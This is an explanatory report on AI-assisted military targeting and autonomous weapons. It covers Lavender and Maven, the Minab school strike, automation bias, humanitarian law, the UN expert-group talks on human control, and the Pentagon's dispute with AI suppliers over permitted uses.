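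3. It lists whatever scores above a threshold, sometimes ranked and with a suggested weapon.
4. Analysts check the entries, lawyers may advise on whether an attack would be legal, and a commander approves or refuses it.

The commander is therefore choosing from a list whose threshold somebody else has set. That threshold is especially important when the software is searching for fighters, because most people aren't fighters. Suppose 20,000 of a region's million adults are fighters. A program that finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians will list 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so 35% of the list is wrong. To get that share down to 10%, the program could wrongly mark only about one civilian in 500.

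Israel's military reportedly uses several such tools in Gaza. The Conversation describes one called Habsora that lists buildings, another called Lavender that lists people, and a third, "Where's Daddy?", that alerts the military when a listed person returns home, often to his family. The military describes Lavender very differently. It does say that it uses Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, to select targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

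### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), which relies on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The number depended on the score the army required. One officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to pick out police and civil defence workers.

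The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After that, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and described his role as a stamp of approval.

The IDF, Israel's military, responded in a statement to the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The statement didn't address the three figures.

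| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The army has a tool that brings together intelligence on suspected operatives | Reported and confirmed |
| The tool predicts who is a militant | Reported and denied |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Reported. The IDF gives no number, and denies that the database is a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| About 10% of them were marked wrongly | Reported, neither confirmed nor denied |
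| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each | Reported. The IDF gives no time, but says its rules require an independent check |

McKernan and Davies (2024) also give the figure of 37,000 in the Guardian article *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets*, but this isn't independent confirmation because +972 Magazine had shared the officers' accounts with them, as Fortune (2024) notes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

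The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An army can require an independent check that some of its officers skip. The accounts do contradict each other on whether the tool predicts anything. But a database that scores people by how closely their records resemble those of known members would be making predictions, even if the IDF describes it differently.

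### 3,700 people and 206 hours

If the figures are right, the software wrongly marked 3,700 people (10% of the 37,000 on its list). At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days.

A 20-second check that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake but hardly any other errors, so most of the 3,700 people wrongly marked would stay on the list. A real review would have been slow but possible. A typical report to the Allegheny County hotline takes at least 30 minutes. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about nine weeks for a team of 50.

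These results depend on reported figures that may not be compatible. The error rate comes from one early sample, and the army reportedly changed the threshold for marking people. The sample also tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. If it counted ministry clerks as correctly marked, 3,700 is too low, because they aren't lawful targets. But the army may not have attacked everyone it marked, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 it struck. The 20 seconds may also cover only one step, with other people checking the location and the likely civilian harm.

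Longer reviews sometimes catch serious errors. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's files as the only evidence against them. It was a list of about 1,000 school pupils sitting an exam. He noticed the mistake because he opened the document and could read Arabic. The hotline staff in Allegheny also caught wrong scores by looking at the original records.

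Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, an officer who checks a name only against the software's own file will often find that the file matches the recommendation even when its data are wrong.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The best-known American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, which was meant to help analysts find objects in drone footage. It is now the Maven Smart System, made by the data analytics company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. A language model inside it, Anthropic's Claude, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who reviews such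 a draft starts from an argument for the strike written by the same system that recommended it.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This figure gives an idea of the pace, not of the time spent on each target, since many people worked at once and some of the planning came earlier. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer says that planning 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the work for twice as many in two weeks. He was promoting his product, but Palantir's critics could cite the same figure against it.

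Officials have confirmed little. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to decide faster than the enemy could react. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

The war in Ukraine is the other conflict with the most reporting on such software. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reported in November 2026 that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves raise further problems, which belong under the topic of autonomous weapons.

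### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though other counts differ somewhat. The article gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, citing anonymous officials involved in it.

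The school's site had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and painted playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military facility. Staff entered the school into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

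Several things that might have stopped the strike had gone:

- The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time for finalising targets. With Maven, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.
- Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why they expected this.
- The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Centcom's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

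Palantir says that checking the data in Maven and spotting flaws in the intelligence are not its job, and that nothing shows its software was to blame, the Los Angeles Times reports. Even if this is true, the software may have contributed to the error, because an officer who assumes that the targeting system would have warned her about old data may not check for it herself. The emergency doctor makes the same mistake when she skips a check because she assumes that a ranking already accounts for her patient's medication.

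Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed "Humans — not AI", because people had let the data go stale. They have a point. The misclassification was years old, and planners without Maven might well have bombed the school too. The error was also not a failure to recognise an object, which Maven reportedly does correctly about 60% of the time. But those humans include the people who demanded that pace and cut the reviewers. An inquiry that stopped at the analyst who failed to update a database would create another moral crumple zone.

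### Investigations, finished and unfinished

One investigation of the Minab strike has published its findings. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. The White House denounced the UN's Human Rights Council in response and said that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

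The Pentagon's own report on the school strike has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the elections, as well as proposals in Congress to force its release. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war.

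The public doesn't know whether Maven ranked the school highly or merely passed on an entry from the database, how long anyone looked at that entry, or whether a lawyer saw it. In Gaza, nobody outside the army can say which strikes began with a name from Lavender.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and two of the three men in the vehicle died. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software clearly mattered, since without it the commander might not have known about the vehicle. But detecting a vehicle is different from deciding that the people in it are fighters, and the published account doesn't show who made that judgement or on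 what evidence. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported remains classified.

### One minute to overrule a Patriot

A much older case shows that a veto may offer little protection. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004.

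The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radar. It seemed on the screen to be heading for the battery. The crew sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They then had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew were free to hold fire, but they had almost no basis for doing so. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. The rules for classifying something as this kind of missile were too broad for Iraq, and their training had focused on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed, but waiting would have put their own lives at risk if the system was right.

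Van Diggelen (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argues that people can control a military system both during an event and beforehand. Most of what led to the Tornado's loss happened beforehand, when other people chose the classification rules, designed the training and sent the battery into action without its communications. Van Diggelen also warns against giving a person the dull job of acting as a failsafe.

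The school in Minab was an easier case than an incoming missile because a building stays in place, and the United States chose the day the war began. The government therefore caused any shortage of time to check the school.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 paper by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that a little training could increase automation bias instead of reducing it. In their experiment, they asked 9,000 adults, in representative samples from nine countries, to identify aircraft. Participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or system was.

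People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, and levelled off among those who knew most. How difficult the task was and how the adviser was described also mattered.

The researchers didn't randomly choose who learned about AI, so the results don't prove that a short course would make an officer trust it more. People who seek out a little information about AI may simply like it more. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for their decision. Still, an army that gives its staff a one-day introduction to a new system should at least test whether they become better at rejecting its wrong suggestions or only more comfortable accepting them.

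### What the law asks of a commander

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no exception for software. Three of its rules matter most here.

Under the principle of distinction, a commander may attack only fighters and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, she must treat him as one. The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so neither a score of 90 nor a list that is 90% right on average is enough by itself to justify an attack. She needs grounds for believing that the particular person she would attack is a fighter.

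Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the commander anticipates. Errors in the list distort both sides of that comparison. Suppose an army attacks 100 marked men at home, and each strike also kills five relatives. A commander who assumes the list is correct expects to kill 100 fighters and 500 civilians. If 10% of the names are wrong, the strikes kill 90 fighters and 510 civilians, and ten of the strikes kill 60 people for no military advantage.

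Software may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but it cannot decide how many deaths would be too many. Abraham's sources said that the IDF had allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually. If the sources are right, whoever set this threshold substituted it for the commander's judgement and should be held responsible for that.

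The duty to take precautions requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if she learns that the target is civilian. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. The Patriot crew could do very little in a minute. The school in Minab had its own website, so a basic search might have been enough to identify it as a school.

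The law judges a commander on the information available to her at the time, as the IDF's statement also stresses. Commanders can't inspect every photograph themselves and have always had to rely on their staff. They can presumably rely on software too, but only for questions it has been shown to answer well. If nobody has told a commander whether the software checks the age of its data, she is guessing when she assumes it does. A commander who has 200 targets to approve by morning may be unable to meet these duties however conscientious she is, in which case much of the responsibility lies with whoever assigned her that many.

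### The case that software can spare civilians

People make fatal targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its computer system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In the Patriot case, by contrast, the machine was wrong and the crew trusted it. In August 2021 American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike.

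Soldiers may also be angry, frightened or grieving. One of the Israelis interviewed about Lavender, quoted in the London Review of Books, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said that the machine "did it coldly". A program has no desire for revenge, but if someone sets its threshold to carry out a vengeful policy, it will apply that policy exactly.

The stronger argument is that software could look for reasons not to attack. It could compare every target with maps of schools and hospitals, or flag a building whose walls have moved since the last review. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. An unnamed person quoted by the Los Angeles Times said these functions have already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor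 that militaries rarely get such features because they seldom request them.

The Israeli military has claimed that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties, but critics call the system unproven. Shabibi finds no evidence that early versions of Maven reduced harm in Somalia, and reports that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

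Better accuracy may also not reduce the total harm:

civilian harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

If software halves the civilian harm per strike but lets an army carry out four times as many strikes, total civilian harm doubles. This could happen, because armies have bought these systems largely for speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the systems' main use now is to generate as many high-value targets as possible. By July 2026, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November.

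Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An army that doesn't investigate whom it killed can't know whether its software is helping. An army could also test its staff before any attack by adding known schools with old military labels to a practice target list, giving the staff the usual time to review it, and counting how many schools they remove.

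## Human control of autonomous weapons

Target-recommendation software leaves the attack to a person, but an autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human carrying out those steps. The person who activated it may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where.

Some of these weapons are old and fairly simple. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. Newer software can recognise many more kinds of target, including people. Most governments say humans must keep control of such weapons. They have argued for more than a decade about whether a commander controls a strike if she only set limits beforehand.

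### Control or judgement

In April 2013, Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised the subject of autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) described weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The same month Article 36, a small British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and others later adopted the phrase.

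Later that year the group explained what it meant. It said the people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. It also said that a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36's standard doesn't necessarily require anyone to approve each strike. In the law of armed conflict, one attack can include several strikes, just as an artillery barrage can include 20 shells. But if an army calls a month of bombing a single attack, one approval covers all of it. The standard therefore works only if attacks stay small, and much of the later debate has been about how to keep them small.

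The United States already had a different standard. Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the American delegation told the UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It added that judgement over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon. For example, a commander can exercise judgement in launching a weapon that she cannot control afterwards.

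The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. It has two main safeguards:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Senior officials must review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent military need.

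The first safeguard resembles one later proposed at the United Nations talks. The second is a decision about whether to have the weapon at all, which Wood and Rebera consider the most important decision. Both are American policy, so the department can change them without asking Congress or any other country.

### What the expert group proposed

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The instrument could therefore be a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration.

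By December 2025 the group had a fairly complete draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). (The initials stand for the expert group and for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It would prohibit using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For the rest, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by several measures:

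- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people who use the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use.
- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
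- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve the target. The draft states that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human has set the parameters of its targets. Before the group settled on "context-appropriate", its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states to consider between sessions whether the term acknowledged that people can exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). The measures suggest that the term does include indirect control.

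### Thirty minutes over three radars

Suppose a commander wants to disable an enemy's air defences before her own aircraft arrive. She has a drone with two missiles and software that recognises the signals of two types of military radar. She limits it to those types, a rectangle of 40 square kilometres, 30 minutes and two engagements. She launches it at 14:00, and it fires at one radar at 14:11 and another at 14:26. It does not fire at a third radar that switches on at 14:28, because it has used both engagements.

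| | What the commander decided | What she left to the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two types of military radar | Which radars to strike |
| Place | The rectangle, after her staff checked it for civilian sites | The exact points of impact |
| Time | 14:00 to 14:30 | 14:11 and 14:26 |
| Number | At most two engagements | Whether to use none, one or both |
| Civilian harm | Whether the expected harm would be excessive | Nothing, since it has no means of weighing harm |

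The last row is the hardest for her because she doesn't know which radars the drone will strike, so her assessment has to cover every radar it might strike. Suppose two of the three stand on empty hills, and the third is next to a block of flats, where a missile would kill 12 civilians. If the drone is equally likely to strike any of them, the average is four deaths per strike, but any single strike would kill either no one or 12 people. She might think four deaths acceptable for the loss of a radar, and 12 excessive, so the sensible course is to redraw the rectangle to leave out the flats.

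The length of the mission matters because her information goes out of date. Suppose that in any half-hour there is a 1% chance that a group of refugees stops beside one of the radars. If the drone flies for 30 minutes, the chance of this happening is 1%. If it flies for 24 hours, and the half-hours are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38%. Her decision at 14:00 was equally careful in both cases, but much more can happen during the longer mission that she could not have considered.

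Limiting the number of engagements per drone lowers the chance that a drone makes a mistake. If it misidentifies its target in 5% of engagements, two engagements carry about a 10% chance of at least one mistake, while 20 carry a 64% chance. But an army can easily evade this limit, perhaps by accident, by using many drones. If it launches 100, it can expect about ten mistaken strikes even if each drone keeps to its limit of two engagements. The December draft refers to limiting "the scale of the operation", which would presumably mean counting all the drones' engagements together.

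Military radars are about the easiest case for autonomous weapons, because a military radar that is transmitting will still be a military radar half an hour later. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from things that are military only because of their use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, so a drone set to attack that type of bus would have to detect how the bus was being used at the time.

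Suppose, finally, that at 14:20 the commander learns that a school bus has broken down beside one of the radars. The law requires her to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the drone has a working radio link, she is on the loop and can call it off. If the enemy has jammed the link, she cannot stop the drone, and its timer runs for another ten minutes. Under the December draft, states could field a weapon that has only the timer and that nobody can recall, because the draft lists timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself.

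### Is this control at all?

Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group that preset limits are a poor substitute for a decision made at the time of the attack. The person using the weapon has to judge at that moment whether civilian harm is excessive, in surroundings that change quickly. By this standard, a commander who relies on preset limits controls little beyond the launch.

The military might reply that a delay before a weapon strikes does not necessarily rule out human control, since a cruise missile can also take an hour or more to arrive.

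A commander who fires a missile commits to the strike in advance, much as the drone's commander does, but she knows what the missile will hit. The target can still be wrong, as it was when missiles struck the school in Minab, where their planners had sent them. But someone could have checked that one building beforehand. The drone's commander has to check everything in the drone's rectangular search area that the software might identify as a radar.

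The Red Cross takes a position between these. It told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session in the final week of talks, records this statement and the replies. On the Red Cross's view, the radar drone may well meet this requirement if the rectangle is small and the staff have checked the area properly, but it probably wouldn't if it were sent over a city with a day's fuel.

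That position seems the most workable of the three. It also fits the tracking condition, since the drone responds to the commander's reasons only as far as her limits express them. She can set a limit that rules out strikes near the flats, for example, but not one that stops a strike if something looks odd.

The text gives no figures for how large the area may be or how long the weapon may operate, as the Red Cross also pointed out. A state could send a weapon over an entire province for a month and still claim to have limited its area and duration. The legality of that use would depend on whether anyone could anticipate the effects, and the state's own lawyers would be the first to judge.

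One proposal for stricter wording, apparently Ireland's, would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The crew of the Patriot battery had a minute, and even that helped them little. But Singapore's argument concerns missile defence, and it doesn't follow that a drone searching for radars over half an hour must also operate without supervision.

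### What changed in the last week

UNODA (2026) lists a draft of the report from 7 July, a revision from 3 September and the final version. The group adopted the report by consensus on Friday 4 September. (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, dates the agreement to Saturday. The chair had proposed on Friday to "stop the clock", which diplomats do when they expect to miss a deadline.)

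The most contested change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel explained that some readers took the old phrase to mean ongoing human control while the weapon operates. It said that people might instead exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one part of the control a weapon may need, but that the judgement must remain human.

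In the radar example, the 30-minute timer controls the drone when no person is watching. Under the old phrase, the commander's side would have to argue that the timer is human control because a human set it. Under the new phrase, the timer can count as control, and her decision to set it at 30 minutes is the human judgement. Bonnie Docherty saw the risk in this. In her 1 September statement for Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she urged states to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Greece accepted the new phrase because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

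In den Bosch presented the adopted report a week later. He said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them. His summary is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The December phrase had begun with "context-appropriate", and context remained part of the argument to the end. Canada, for example, wanted context to determine whether control should be direct or indirect.

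Other changes between December and September are easier to list:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that "can" identify, select and engage a target without a human operator in those tasks | The chair recorded that capability decides, whatever the weapon's purpose or primary function |
| Mission parameters | The weapon can't "significantly" modify them alone | The chair's revision uses "material" for this kind of change |
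| Targets | Military objects only | The July draft had dropped the restriction |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from both if the weapon can't be used lawfully | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |

In den Bosch, the chair, explained the deletion in the last row to delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left it for possible negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this but carried on. His suggestions that week had also left out the number of engagements, which the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore. The arithmetic above supports their request, because a time limit doesn't restrain a weapon that can strike 20 times in half an hour.

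The wording of some measures had also become weaker. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. The Red Cross read "can" as meaning that users must be able to impose a limit, even if they don't always do so, and insisted that all the measures are required. Canada said it didn't regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

Hours before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood the definition's phrase "specific group of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of that session. It means targets that the people planning the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its targets from within a category still meets the definition. So a drone sent against "radars in this rectangle" is an autonomous weapon, but a drone sent against the three radars of one battery,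 which the commander's staff had already identified, may not be. That is reasonable for three radars, but the chair's explanation set no maximum size for a formation, so a weapon sent against a much larger one might also fall outside the definition.

Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes. It still wanted the text to be the basis for negotiations.

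### The November conference

The report then went to the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended before dawn on the 21st. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the treaty's parties, a majority. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, and campaigners wanted them finished within a year, according to a joint statement by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots.

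Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the UN conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, gives the verb as "elaborate". The expert group has until the end of 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

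The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Infocom, a Greek news site, reported that a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse. The diplomat's summary may be fairer. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, also sent the subject back to the experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported, but this time the experts at least have an agreed text to work from.

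The main positions are now fairly clear.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts all others. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon's software would have to recognise that.

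Treaty supporters largely agree. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate. Those 163 presumably include some that are content to wait. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law for itself.

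Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It agrees that human control is important but says each state should decide what form it takes. Diplomats said Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions in November.

The United States also opposed a binding mandate. In 2021 it had preferred a non-binding text clarifying what the law already requires. Its own directive sets a standard it accepts, "appropriate" human judgment, and a treaty might replace that standard with one it can't revise.

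**Türkiye**, a major exporter of armed drones, joined the consensus in September after putting its interpretation on record. It said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

Russia and Austria both say that humans must control autonomous weapons, but they disagree about who may judge whether a particular weapon meets that standard. If each state judges for itself, a commander who sends a drone over a province for a month needs only her own government's approval. Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, as A News notes in an explainer. The states that make most of these weapons could then decline to join the treaty.

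### Could a weapon obey the law better than a soldier?

Russia also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known version of this argument since the late 2000s. He compares these weapons with how soldiers actually behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

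Arkin's strongest point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't stop, because waiting could kill him. An army can risk losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until it is certain that the car is a threat. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that blocks attacks that would break rules written by people. It resembles the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' design for AI predictors.

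The argument is right that banning a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would lead to more deaths. But it depends on software that can identify lawful targets, and this ability remains unproven when the targets are people. The governor can enforce a rule against attacking anyone who is surrendering only if the system can recognize surrender. Military radars are much easier to identify, so the argument supports the commander's drone better than it supports a weapon that targets soldiers in a town.

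Errors also spread differently in autonomous weapons than among soldiers. Individual soldiers tend to make different mistakes, but if a program misidentifies a certain farm vehicle as a rocket launcher, every copy of it will do the same until somebody notices. But one correction can also fix every copy, provided the army investigates its strikes and finds the fault.

A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order. A weapon can't, unless its makers built in rules that its commander can't switch off.

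The December draft states that responsibility can't be transferred to machines, but that statement doesn't identify who is responsible for a particular mistake. Suppose the commander's drone destroys a civilian weather radar. If the radar was marked on her staff's map and nobody checked the map, the responsibility is hers or her staff's. If the software confused two signals that its testers should have compared, the testers are responsible. If the weather service had installed an unfamiliar type of radar that morning, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

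Criminal law generally punishes intentional or reckless acts, so a careless mistake may not be a war crime. The state can still owe compensation for an unlawful strike by its forces. The weather service could then claim against the state, but no individual would have to explain the decision to the public. The commander can fill that role if she understood the drone's limits and accepted the role in advance, as the tracing condition requires.

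### When the supplier sets the limits

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks, insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. A department spokesman said it had no wish to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having the power to decide which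 lawful uses it could make of a product it had bought.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Claude was still ranking targets inside Maven when the United States attacked Iran the next day.

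OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the order against Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", even for autonomous weapons. The clause OpenAI published is narrower. It forbids using the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

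The effect of that clause depends on how often rules require human control. Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, requires appropriate levels of human judgement. If judgement and control are different, as the United States has told the UN talks, the clause may prohibit very little that the department would otherwise do. Human responsibility also differs from human control, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon she can't call back.

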